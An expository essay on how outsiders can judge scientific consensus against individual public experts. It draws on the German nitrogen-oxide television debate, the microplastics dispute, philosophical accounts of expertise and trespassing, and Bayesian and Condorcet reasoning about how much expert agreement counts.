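# Weighing Scientific Consensus Against the Experts Who Speak in Public

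## The problem of an outsider who must rely on experts

Non-scientists learn most of what they know about scientific opinion from the few scientists whom journalists quote, broadcasters invite and large audiences follow online. These scientists are not a random sample of their fields, so their views may differ from the scientific consensus, meaning agreement among a large majority of the relevant experts on a stated claim. A relevant expert is someone whose research or practice bears on the exact question. Philosophers since Plato have asked how an outsider, someone without the training to judge a scientific question directly, can decide whom to believe.

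A German television audience faced this problem on 27 January 2019, when the talk show *Anne Will* invited two professors to discuss nitrogen oxides, gases in diesel exhaust. European law set a limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and German cities were considering bans on diesel cars to meet it. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist and former president of the German Society for Pneumology, argued that the limit had no scientific justification. Heinz-Erich Wichmann, an epidemiologist (a researcher who studies patterns of disease in populations), defended it. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann uses the broadcast as a test case in *Experts*. He writes that Köhler was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited study after study. Press reports the next day described a bewildered audience.

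The German broadcaster DW's *Is nitrogen oxide really that dangerous?* (2019), published a few days before the show, set out Köhler's arguments, which were easy to follow. He granted that people in polluted districts die somewhat earlier on average, but said smoking, drinking or lack of exercise might explain that. A study for Germany's Federal Environment Agency had put deaths from nitrogen oxides at 6,000 to 13,000 a year, but he argued that lung doctors, who see smokers die every day, never see a patient die of exhaust. But a position paper by his own former society drew on some 400 scientific papers and concluded that the gases harm elderly and ill people even below the legal limit. To choose between the two, a viewer would have to know how well those studies had separated the effects of exhaust from those of smoking, which hardly any viewer could find out.

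### Why reliance on others is unavoidable

The viewer's position is ordinary. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) began by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He doubted that he could do it at all for some beliefs, such as his belief in relativity, because he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the relevant papers.

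In Hardwig's formula for such beliefs, an outsider B has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe a claim p. B's reasons concern A, for instance that A has carried out the long inquiry that the question requires. Hardwig argued that B's belief in p is rational even if B has not made the inquiry, could never make it, cannot assess A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. He reasoned that if people had to hold the evidence themselves to be rational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and individuals would grow less rational as their society learned more.

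Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles, which had 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data, then searched more than two million photographs for 47 events. One of the physicists told him that no single university could have run the experiment, and Hardwig added that many authors of such a paper will not know how a given number in it was obtained. He concluded that people who always insisted on judging for themselves would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs. It is usually rational to defer, which means adopting the experts' view, or their degree of confidence, in place of one's own assessment. An outsider may raise objections but must let the experts decide whether those objections are any good.

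The end of the Köhler affair qualifies this a little. His group had claimed that a smoker breathes in about as much nitrogen oxide in a few months as a non-smoker does in 80 years, and argued that the limit had to be too strict because smokers do not die within months. The newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* checked the arithmetic. The smoker would need between six and 32 years, Harris and Fischer (2019) reported for Euronews in *Breathe again*. Köhler admitted the mistake and explained that as a pensioner he did practically everything himself, without even a secretary. So a newspaper can sometimes catch an error in an expert's argument. But Köhler also maintained that the order of magnitude was right and that his central claim stood, according to DW's *German lung doctors admit to mistakes in study* (2019), and the public again needed specialists to judge that reply.

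Hardwig had less to offer the viewer who watches two experts disagree. He granted that the outsider has no way to decide between them without ranking them, which means asking still other experts. If ranking is impossible, the outsider must suspend judgement or, where a decision cannot wait, choose on grounds that are admittedly not rational. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman thought this too pessimistic. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argued that an outsider who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons for thinking that one expert's grounds are better than a rival's. He named five sources of evidence for such a judgement, including the experts' interests and past records. Both philosophers allow for ranking experts, but they differ over how much of it an outsider can do.

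### Evidence, opinion and commentary

The audience of *Anne Will* saw one professor on each side. That ratio reflected public commentary, which is what individual experts say in news media, on social media, in podcasts or in open letters. Viewers could learn very little from it about how opinion was distributed among specialists, and nothing about the state of the evidence, meaning what the existing studies support when taken together.

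The evidence on nitrogen oxides was extensive but had a known weakness. Traffic emits pollutants as a mixture, so population statistics alone may not isolate the effect of any one gas. Köhler emphasized such limits, but the society had also acknowledged this one in its position paper, which called for stricter rules. A reader who heard about it only from Köhler could easily have thought the other side had overlooked it.

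The distribution of opinion is harder to establish. Köhler's appeal went to 3,800 lung doctors and gathered 112 signatures, about 3%. That total included its four authors, two of whom were engineers, according to the Science Media Center's *Internationale Experten zu Stellungnahme von Lungenärzten*. The percentage is at best a rough guide to expert opinion, because a doctor who did not sign may have disagreed, agreed but disliked signing things, or never opened the letter, and a lung doctor need not have studied exhaust. Grundmann states that the overwhelming majority of scientific experts shared Wichmann's view, but he cites no count. A survey of the specialists would have measured this directly. The German Center for Lung Research saw no reliable findings that called for a change to the limits.

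The commentary left out these proportions. A hundred doctors make an impressive headline, and the German transport minister wrote to the European Commission asking it to review the limits.

Expert opinion can also differ from what the evidence supports. Specialists may agree on the basis of thin data because nobody has yet run a better study, and new data may take years to change their minds. Goldman's account of expertise helps to separate opinion from evidence by distinguishing a field's primary questions, such as whether a gas does harm at a given dose, from its secondary questions, which concern what evidence exists and how prominent researchers assess it. Someone can be wrong on a primary question and still be a sound guide to the secondary ones. An outsider can use this distinction when reading interviews, because a scientist may give different answers to "What do you think?" and "What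 do most of your colleagues think?", and an interview often contains only the first answer.

### Disputes among specialists and disputes in public

The dispute over nitrogen oxides was mostly public. Specialists discussed the limits of their methods, as they do in every field, but there is little sign that they disagreed about whether the gases are harmful. The dispute over tiny plastic particles in the human brain is of a different kind.

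In February 2025 a team that included the toxicologist Matthew Campen published measurements of such particles in *Nature Medicine*. Live Science reported that concentrations in healthy brains had risen by roughly 50% between 2016 and 2024, and that the average brain held about the weight of a plastic spoon. By November another group had formally challenged the study in a "Matters arising" letter. According to Fortune (2026), they objected to limited contamination controls and missing validation steps. In January 2026 the chemist Dušan Materić told *The Guardian* that more than half of the field's most prominent papers were open to serious doubt. Campen replied in Chemistry World (2026) that the researchers were using the best methods available and that results from different laboratories were becoming consistent. The argument continued in September, when Materić complained of papers without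 "sufficient quality control" in The Transmitter's *Measuring plastic in the brain* (2026).

The two disputes differ in who objected and where, though in a short news item both look like one credentialed person contradicting another. Campen's critics questioned how his team had measured the plastic in a formal reply to the paper, and the team agreed that the field must improve on their results. Grundmann notes that Köhler had never done research on nitrogen oxides. Köhler made his case through an article in a doctors' journal, a list of signatures and television.

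How far experts agree also depends on the exact claim. *After One Scientist Questions New Microplastics Findings, Others Fire Back* (Osaka, 2026) reports that many scientists answered Materić that plastic particles certainly enter the human body. How much accumulates in the organs remains uncertain, largely because of doubts about one method of analysis. Commentary tends to treat the two claims as one. Roger Kuhlman, a former chemist at the Dow Chemical Company, called the criticisms a "bombshell" that forced a rethink of everything known about microplastics in the body, which is a much broader claim than that the quantities are in doubt.

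When a question is disputed only in public, an outsider can mostly settle it by finding out what the specialists think. But if the specialists are also divided, that is a reason to stay unsure and to be wary of anyone on either side who sounds certain.

### How far one endorsement should move a belief

Probability theory offers a way to put numbers on this. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for revising odds in the light of new evidence:

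posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Goldman applies the rule to testimony by treating an expert's belief as the evidence.

Suppose an outsider gives a claim a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. An expert endorses true claims of this sort 70% of the time and false ones 30% of the time, so her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or 7/3. Multiplying the outsider's odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 70%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 true and 100 false claims, she endorses 70 true ones and 30 false ones, so 70 of the 100 claims she endorses are true. If the outsider had started at 10%, the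 same endorsement would raise the probability only to about 21%. And if an expert, however distinguished, would endorse a claim just as readily when it is false as when it is true, the ratio is 1 and the endorsement should not change the probability.

This seems to conflict with Hardwig, who held that an outsider's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim, because the case for the claim is no stronger once the outsider has learned that the expert has evidence for it. He was right that an endorsement adds no new measurement to the field's evidence. But an outsider who has never seen the measurements still learns something from the endorsement, provided that experts endorse true claims more often than false ones. Hardwig thought that most of his argument would hold however philosophers defined "evidence".

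The rule also shows why the television audience could not tell which professor to believe. If both professors are as reliable as the expert in the example, and formed their views separately, one endorsement multiplies the odds by 7/3 and one denial multiplies them by 3/7. The two cancel, and the viewer is back at 50%. The viewer can favor one side only if the professors differ in reliability. Suppose Wichmann endorses 90% of true claims about air pollution and 10% of false ones, while Köhler, outside his own research, endorses 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Wichmann's endorsement of the claim that the gases do harm then multiplies the odds by 9, and Köhler's denial multiplies them by 2/3. The odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

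These figures are invented, and an outsider will rarely have real ones. The ratio must also fit what the outsider has observed. The audience observed that a programme had found a professor willing to deny the claim. With 3,800 lung doctors to choose from, a programme could probably have found such a professor whether the claim was true or false.

In place of the missing figures, an outsider might use a scientist's standing, meaning recognition within the field, which researchers often estimate by counting how many times other papers cite the scientist's work. A citation count measures how much attention colleagues have paid to that work, so it is a weak sign of standing and an even weaker sign that the scientist is right about the question at hand. Scientists cite papers to dispute them as well as to build on them. Grundmann points out that controversial papers and survey articles attract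 especially many citations, and that a high count may reflect competence the scientist has since lost.

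## How to tell who is a relevant expert

Before weighing one expert's word against another's, an outsider has to establish that both are experts on the question. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone an expert. The definition matters most for people whose main work is explaining science to the public, because some definitions count them as experts and others do not.

### What makes someone an expert

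Goldman defined an expert as someone who has more true beliefs about a subject, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. He also required a substantial body of true beliefs, because being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public is not enough. He admitted that this threshold is vague. An expert must also have the skills to find true answers to new questions.

Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, attacked the part of Goldman's definition about beliefs with two invented cases. In one, a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything about conventional medical trials has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug. The oncologists testing the drug may well have some, but they are obviously the people to ask. In the other, a ski instructor called Denny memorizes the answers to 10,000 physiology questions to help his brother cheat in an exam. Denny then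 has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, but no idea how they fit together. Goldman also required experts to be skilled at answering new questions, which would exclude Denny, and Croce built his own definition on that requirement. He defined an expert as someone who can advance the field, which takes a better understanding of it than most people have, along with traits such as curiosity and perseverance.

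By Croce's account, Goldman later defined an expert differently, as someone who can use special knowledge or skill to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems they could not solve alone. Croce thinks this definition includes too many people. A grandmother who remembers a little zoology can teach her grandson how fish breathe, but she is not an expert on fish. The definition also excludes a chemist who makes discoveries but cannot explain them to anyone.

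Croce's definition also has gaps. Grundmann points out that some experts work outside science, such as those who judge the origin and quality of wine, and that mathematicians have helped biology make enormous progress without being experts in biology. He prefers to define experts as people who have more of the evidence on a subject than most, reason from it better, and meet an absolute standard of competence.

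Whether a popular communicator counts as an expert depends on the definition. A television presenter who explains vaccines clearly and accurately is plainly an expert if expertise is the ability to help laypeople. She probably also has more true beliefs about vaccines than most people, though she may be unable to answer a question that is new to the field. Under Croce's definition, she is not an expert unless she could also contribute to vaccine research. Many communicators are in a similar position to Max, a character Grundmann describes. Max cannot do advanced mathematics, but his close friend is a world-famous mathematician who answers any question Max passes on. Max is not a mathematician, even though his answers are nearly always right.

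Readers can reasonably believe a communicator like this about what the specialists think. But if she contradicts them, she has no evidence or skill of her own to support her. Conversely, a researcher who explains things badly may be excellent at research.

### Goldman's sources of evidence

An outsider cannot observe competence directly and has to look for signs of it. Goldman proposed five: the arguments each expert offers, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The value of agreement as evidence depends on how independent the experts are of one another, which the next section covers. The other four can all help an outsider, but they can also mislead.

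Outsiders usually cannot judge an expert's arguments directly, because only someone with the training can tell whether the premises are true. Goldman calls such premises esoteric. He suggested watching how experts answer each other's objections instead. If one answers every objection and the other does not, the first probably knows the subject better. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. The viewers of *Anne Will* had mostly this kind of evidence, and it favored Köhler, who had never done research on the gases. Grundmann doubts that debating performance carries much weight. The philosopher Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

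Credentials are easier to use. Established members of a field grant a doctorate or professional licence to certify that someone has mastered its methods, and an outsider can often look this up in a minute. The search may even show that a quoted expert does not exist. But people can keep their credentials after their judgment in the field has become unreliable. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. In long disputes, both sides tend to have credentialed experts. Levy notes that the campaigners who spread doubt about climate science had an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. A reputation is also worth no more than the field that confers it. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that an astrologer can reason consistently and even eloquently without being able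 to predict anything.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations had unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An outsider should therefore give less weight to a favorable report if a drug company sponsored it. But companies may have preferred to fund studies of drugs that already looked promising, so the gap does not prove that their researchers distorted the findings.

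Evidence of bias is harder to use when both sides have something to gain. When accused of taking industry money, climate sceptics reply that climate scientists depend on grants. Levy thinks an outsider who is seriously unsure cannot weigh one pressure against the other. Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding. Any colleagues an outsider consulted would then have the same bias.

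Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. Outsiders can check an expert's past answers even if they couldn't have worked them out themselves, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. His example was a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today it takes special knowledge to say whether there will be one, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some method that outsiders lack, and outsiders can work this out without learning the method.

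A correct prediction is stronger evidence of expertise when a lucky guess is less likely. Suppose an expert picks the right one of ten equally likely outcomes 70% of the time, and a guesser 10% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that the person is an expert by 7, so three independent successes multiply them by 343. On yes-or-no questions, a guesser is right half the time, so three successes multiply the odds by less than 3, even if the expert is still right 70% of the time.

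Few experts have a record that an outsider can check like this. Goldman conceded that a juror cannot collect one for each witness, and Grundmann notes that many disciplines make no predictions of this sort. A visible success may also be evidence of the wrong skill. In Levy's example, new brake pads that work show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Long experience cannot replace a record of success either, because, as Larrick and Feiler note, it gives accurate feedback only where the task is predictable.

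### Anderson's ranking and tests

The philosopher Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turned criteria like these into a procedure for anyone with a high-school education and access to the web. She ranks people who comment on a technical question in eight levels, from lowest to highest:

1. People without scientific training
2. People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied field
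3. Scientists with a doctorate in another field
4. Scientists from another field whose skills bear on the question, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics
5. Scientists with a doctorate in the field
6. Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field
7. Scientists whose current findings other experts in the field build on
8. Leaders of the field, for instance those who developed its accepted theories or standard methods

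Outsiders should give more weight to people at higher levels, and Anderson thinks the weight should rise especially steeply over the last three.

A highly ranked scientist can still be dishonest, so she adds grounds for distrust, including conflicts of interest, plagiarism or faked data, misleading statistics, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She also tests for responsibility, meaning whether scientists answer to other researchers. Scientists fail if they refuse to share data without good reason, or take their ideas to the press before making their case to experts. They also fail if they promote crackpot theories on other subjects, associate with people who do, or keep repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation.

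An outsider can apply this last test without understanding the science. In Anderson's example, a critic of evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic repeats the claim. If the critic had objected that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have passed the test, because he would have responded to the evidence, even though the objection is false. The test therefore identifies only people who don't try to answer, and a clever bluffer will pass it.

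Köhler would have mixed results on these tests. He took his case to doctors and the public rather than to researchers in the field, but he admitted his arithmetic error.

Anderson applied her criteria to climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and the pages it links to. She found the Oregon Petition, a list of people said to reject the scientific consensus on global warming, with a claimed 31,072 signers in 2008. Only 3,697 of them, about 12%, claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and only 1,400, under 5%, claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, and found one active researcher and six people who said they would not sign again. Someone with no knowledge of climate science can check what the signers studied, and doing so rules out most of them.

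### Whether status predicts accuracy

Anderson's steep weights for the top levels make sense only if the most respected scientists in a field are more accurate than the rest. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested a similar assumption at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants came from medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science, ecology and conservation biology, and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After briefly describing their training and careers to one another, they privately rated everyone in the group, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would do on test questions about the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average rating from the others.

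Each group then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew, for example from unpublished experiments or regulatory databases. Participants wrote down a first answer in private, saw the whole group's answers, usually discussed the differences, and answered again in private.

People in the six workshops agreed closely about who would do well. The correlation between their ratings of themselves and the ratings they received ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. More experienced people had higher status in every workshop. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. Its correlation with the size of people's errors, which is negative when higher-status people were closer to the truth, ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterward. None of the twelve correlations, two for each workshop, was statistically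 significant.

Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing people is the only way to identify the accurate ones, but their data leave room for a small advantage from status. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, and the average is about −0.2, which would mean that status accounts for roughly 4% of the differences in accuracy. The groups had only 13 to 25 members, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The study was therefore too small to distinguish a weak relationship from none, although a strong one would probably have shown up.

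The organizers had chosen all the participants for their relevant training or experience, so the results concern differences among experts. Earlier research that Burgman and colleagues cite found that experts generally estimate facts in their own area better than laypeople do. In every workshop but one, the group's average answer after discussion was about as good as that of its highest-status member, or better. This comparison slightly favors the groups because it uses the high-status member's answer from before the discussion. Still, an outsider probably gains more by finding several people who work on the question than by finding the most eminent one.

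### Experts outside their field

Eminent people can also carry their reputation into subjects they know little about. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) named this practice. A trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the evidence or skills it requires. Ballantyne's leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When studies did not find these benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Manufacturers of vitamin C tablets helped pay for his vitamin C campaign. Pauling was at the top of Anderson's ranking in chemistry but around level 3 in cancer treatment.

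Trespassing is harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which killed most of the dinosaurs. Each is an expert on part of the answer and risks trespassing by making claims about the whole.

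The German dispute was also about a hybridized question, whether nitrogen oxides near the legal limit harm people's health. Dividing the question into parts shows whose work is relevant to each part.

| Part of the question | Whose work bears on it |
|---|---|
| How much of the gases do people breathe in on a busy street? | Atmospheric chemists and others who measure exposure |
| What does that dose do to the lungs? | Toxicologists, and lung specialists who do research on it |
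| Do people with more exposure die earlier, after allowing for smoking and other causes? | Epidemiologists and statisticians |
| How should a doctor treat a patient whose asthma gets worse in traffic? | Practising lung specialists |
| Should a city ban diesel cars? | Economists and transport planners on the costs, but the decision is political |

Köhler directed a hospital and wrote a textbook on lung medicine, according to Grundmann, so he was a relevant expert on treating patients. But his main charge was that the studies had confused correlation with causation, which is a matter for epidemiologists, so he was trespassing on their field. Wichmann was qualified to judge that charge because he was an epidemiologist with ongoing research on these gases. In Anderson's ranking, Wichmann was at level 6 or above and Köhler no higher than 4. Grundmann adds that viewers could have found most of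 this on Wikipedia.

Köhler's remark that lung doctors never see a patient die of exhaust shows why the difference matters. A pollutant that slightly raises a population's death rate need not cause recognizable signs in any one patient, so a doctor could treat thousands of people without noticing the effect. The engineers who helped write his appeal may know a great deal about exhaust emissions without having any special knowledge of their health effects.

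The same method works for whether masks reduce the spread of a virus. An engineer who tests filters knows how many particles a mask stops in the laboratory. To know whether infections fall when a town requires masks, we also need to know how people wear them and when they take them off, so the relevant experts on that question are epidemiologists who run trials or compare towns. A surgeon who has worn masks for thirty years may not have studied either question.

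Accusing someone of trespassing on another field is easy, and the boundaries between fields are often unclear. In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* (2021), the blogger Noah Smith asked who gets to define them. Levy discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Climate science relies heavily on physicists, so an outsider can't tell from Happer's job title whether he is trespassing and would have to look at what he has worked on.

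Some trespassing is also defensible. According to Levy, Watson (2022) sees nothing wrong with experts questioning the conclusions of a closely related field. Ballantyne considers the defence that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, which is how he would justify dismissing astrology. The LessWrong forum post *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* objects that this defence will convince only people who already think astrologers have nothing useful to offer. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that trespassers can justify themselves more often than most philosophers have recognized, but only if they know how and to whom to defer. By that standard, a physicist who has taken the work of climate scientists seriously deserves more of a hearing than one who dismisses it.

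### Whether outsiders can apply the criteria

All of this advice assumes that outsiders can tell where a field's boundaries lie, which interests corrupt experts and whether a reply answers an objection. Levy argues that these judgements require expertise. An outsider who picks the winner of a dispute between experts is judging a question outside her competence, which is what makes trespassers unreliable. Even experts find honest disputes hard to resolve, and in dishonest ones, one side has worked to look credible, with well-qualified spokespeople and sometimes its own institutions and prizes.

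Levy thinks people on all sides already use these criteria, starting from the sources they trust. Someone who trusts the major universities and scientific academies will accept the experts those bodies endorse, and someone who trusts other institutions will accept the experts those institutions endorse. He does not say the criteria are wrong. Checking credentials extends a person's trust from old sources to new ones, but in his view it cannot show which sources deserved trust to begin with.

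Anderson describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When the authors called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that they were trustworthy and knowledgeable experts, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%, respectively. The credentials had not changed, so people were judging expertise partly by whether they liked the conclusion.

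Anderson is more hopeful than Levy. She thinks people can apply the criteria but are often not disposed to. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, report that dismissive attitudes toward scientists were overwhelmingly concentrated among people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method. Teaching the method might therefore help, although a correlation cannot show that it would.

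Levy's argument is strongest for long, organized disputes and weaker when a viewer has never heard of either expert. In that case, the viewer can check whether each expert has published research on the exact question. This takes a few minutes with a search engine for academic papers, and the viewer doesn't have to judge whether the research is right.

As an invented example, suppose that 30 out of 100 people commenting on a topic are relevant experts, and that 90% of the experts have published on it, compared with 10% of the others. If we check whether each person has published on the topic, 27 relevant experts and 7 others pass. Someone who passes has a 79% chance of being a relevant expert, and someone who fails has about a 5% chance. A check like this would have separated Wichmann from Köhler.

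In the disputes Levy has in mind, many of the other commentators will also have published, perhaps in journals that their own side runs. If 80% of them have, 27 relevant experts and 56 others pass the check, so passing raises the chance that a commentator is a relevant expert only from 30% to 33%. The outsider could improve the check by counting only sound journals, but knowing which journals are sound takes either expertise or the kind of prior trust that Levy describes.

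The check will also give the wrong result for some people, so it is better for deciding whom to hear first than for deciding who is right. It would reject a statistician who has never worked on air pollution but has found a real mistake in a study's calculations, and it would pass a researcher whose only paper on the subject was bad.

Levy grants that reminders to look at credentials, funding and support from other experts sometimes help people who already trust the right sources. Much of a television audience may fit that description. A viewer who trusts universities and scientific journals, but wrongly assumes that two professors are equally expert, can correct the mistake without learning any epidemiology. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* makes a similar case about trials, where judges, lawyers and jurors can often tell from credentials and track record that a witness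 is testifying outside their expertise.

Two people can pass all of these checks and still contradict each other. The outsider then has to find out how many other relevant experts take each side, and how much weight their agreement deserves.

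## How much evidence agreement among experts provides

Suppose the viewers of *Anne Will* had been able to ask ten relevant experts instead of two. Eight say that nitrogen oxides do harm near the legal limit, and two say they don't. Each expert is right 70% of the time, like the one in the earlier example, so each endorsement multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each denial by 3/7. The two denials cancel two of the endorsements, which leaves six:

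likelihood ratio = (7/3)⁸ × (3/7)² = (7/3)⁶ ≈ 161

A viewer who started at 50% would end with odds of about 161 to 1, a probability of 99.4%, and one who started at 10% would still reach about 95%. Eight of these experts against two is strong evidence, even though none of them is very reliable alone.

We can multiply the ratios like this only if the opinions are conditionally independent, which means that once we know the truth of the matter, one expert's opinion does not help predict another's. Independent experts will still agree often. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two thirds of the time, because both are usually right. Frequent agreement therefore does not prove copying. Multiplying the ratios becomes a problem when experts tend to make the same mistakes.

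If experts are independent and each is right 70% of the time, only the margin between the two sides matters. A split of 53 to 47 among a hundred experts has a margin of six, so it should make a viewer 99.4% sure, just as six experts who all agreed would. Few people would be that confident after such a close vote, and they would be right to hesitate, because a hundred such experts would almost never split so evenly. The split suggests that the experts are less accurate or less independent than we assumed.

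### The Condorcet jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result about majorities in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. In its simplest form it has three assumptions:

- Every voter has the same probability p of being right.
- That probability is above one half.
- The votes are conditionally independent.

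With an odd number of voters, so that there are no ties, the majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter. Its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 92% with 11, and more than 99.99% with 101. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 58% of the time, and it takes around 10,000 voters to reach 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, when each of 11 voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

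The theorem gives the chance, before the votes are known, that the majority will be right, whereas the calculation for the ten experts starts from a particular result. Both assume that the experts judge independently. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) discusses the difficulty of assuming this about philosophers. Some philosophers reply to sceptics that we need not suspend judgement when people disagree if one side is much larger.

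### Experts who share their errors

Scientists read the same papers, learn from the same teachers and often use the same instruments. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that outsiders who don't know of such connections may treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, arguing that even if two experts have never influenced each other, a third has very often influenced both, and that outsiders can know this about experts in general.

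Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, averaging measurements whose errors are correlated. If n measurements all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent measurements:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, ten experts count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. We can apply this to the 8–2 split by shrinking the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the same proportion, which means raising 161 to the power 0.18. The ratio falls to about 2.5, and the viewer who started at 50% ends at about 72% instead of 99.4%.

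| Correlation between experts | Effective number of ten experts | Probability after an 8–2 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 72% |

However many experts are added, they count as at most 1/r independent experts, where r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand experts count as fewer than two independent ones.

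The formula is a rule of thumb. It is exact for the precision of an average, but not for yes-or-no opinions, and outsiders will almost never know r. Also, r must be the correlation that remains once we know the truth, since accurate experts agree simply because they are accurate. Finally, the formula treats every pair of experts as equally connected, though in a real field a few research groups may work closely together while others have little to do with them.

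Experts can share errors without ever having met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who judges by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, Barnett argues, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of one test.

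The equivalent in a laboratory science is a field in which everyone uses the same technique. If several laboratories measure plastic in brain tissue with one method, their agreement is good evidence that they carried out the procedure correctly, but much weaker evidence that the method measures plastic accurately. One laboratory using a different method might add more evidence than ten others using the same one.

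### Followers who add nothing

Goldman's extreme case of dependence is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, but someone who has already heard him learns nothing from them. Likewise, a rumour is no more credible the fourth time we hear it if all four people got it from the same source and none of them checked it.

He proved the point with the rule for revising odds. Call the leader X, the follower Y and the claim H. The likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is the leader's own ratio multiplied by a second one for the follower:

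P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false)

A blind follower always agrees with the leader, so both probabilities are 1 and so is the second ratio. Goldman noticed that the ratio is 1 for any follower, blind or not, who is just as likely to repeat the leader's false claims as the true ones. He called such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

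Suppose the leader endorses 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and the follower repeats 80% of whatever the leader endorses. Both will endorse 56% of true claims and 24% of false ones. That ratio is 7/3, the same as for the leader's endorsement alone. The follower's agreement therefore adds no evidence, even though the follower sometimes dissents and may look independent to an outsider.

A follower who catches some of the leader's mistakes does add evidence. If she repeats 90% of the leader's true claims but only 50% of the false ones, both will endorse 63% of true claims and 15% of false ones. That ratio of 4.2 is enough to raise a probability of 50% to 81%, compared with 70% for the leader alone. Goldman describes two ways an expert can add such evidence. She can reach her opinion without relying on the leader, for instance through a separate experiment. Or she can listen to the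 leader's reasons, look for objections the leader had not considered, and agree only after answering them.

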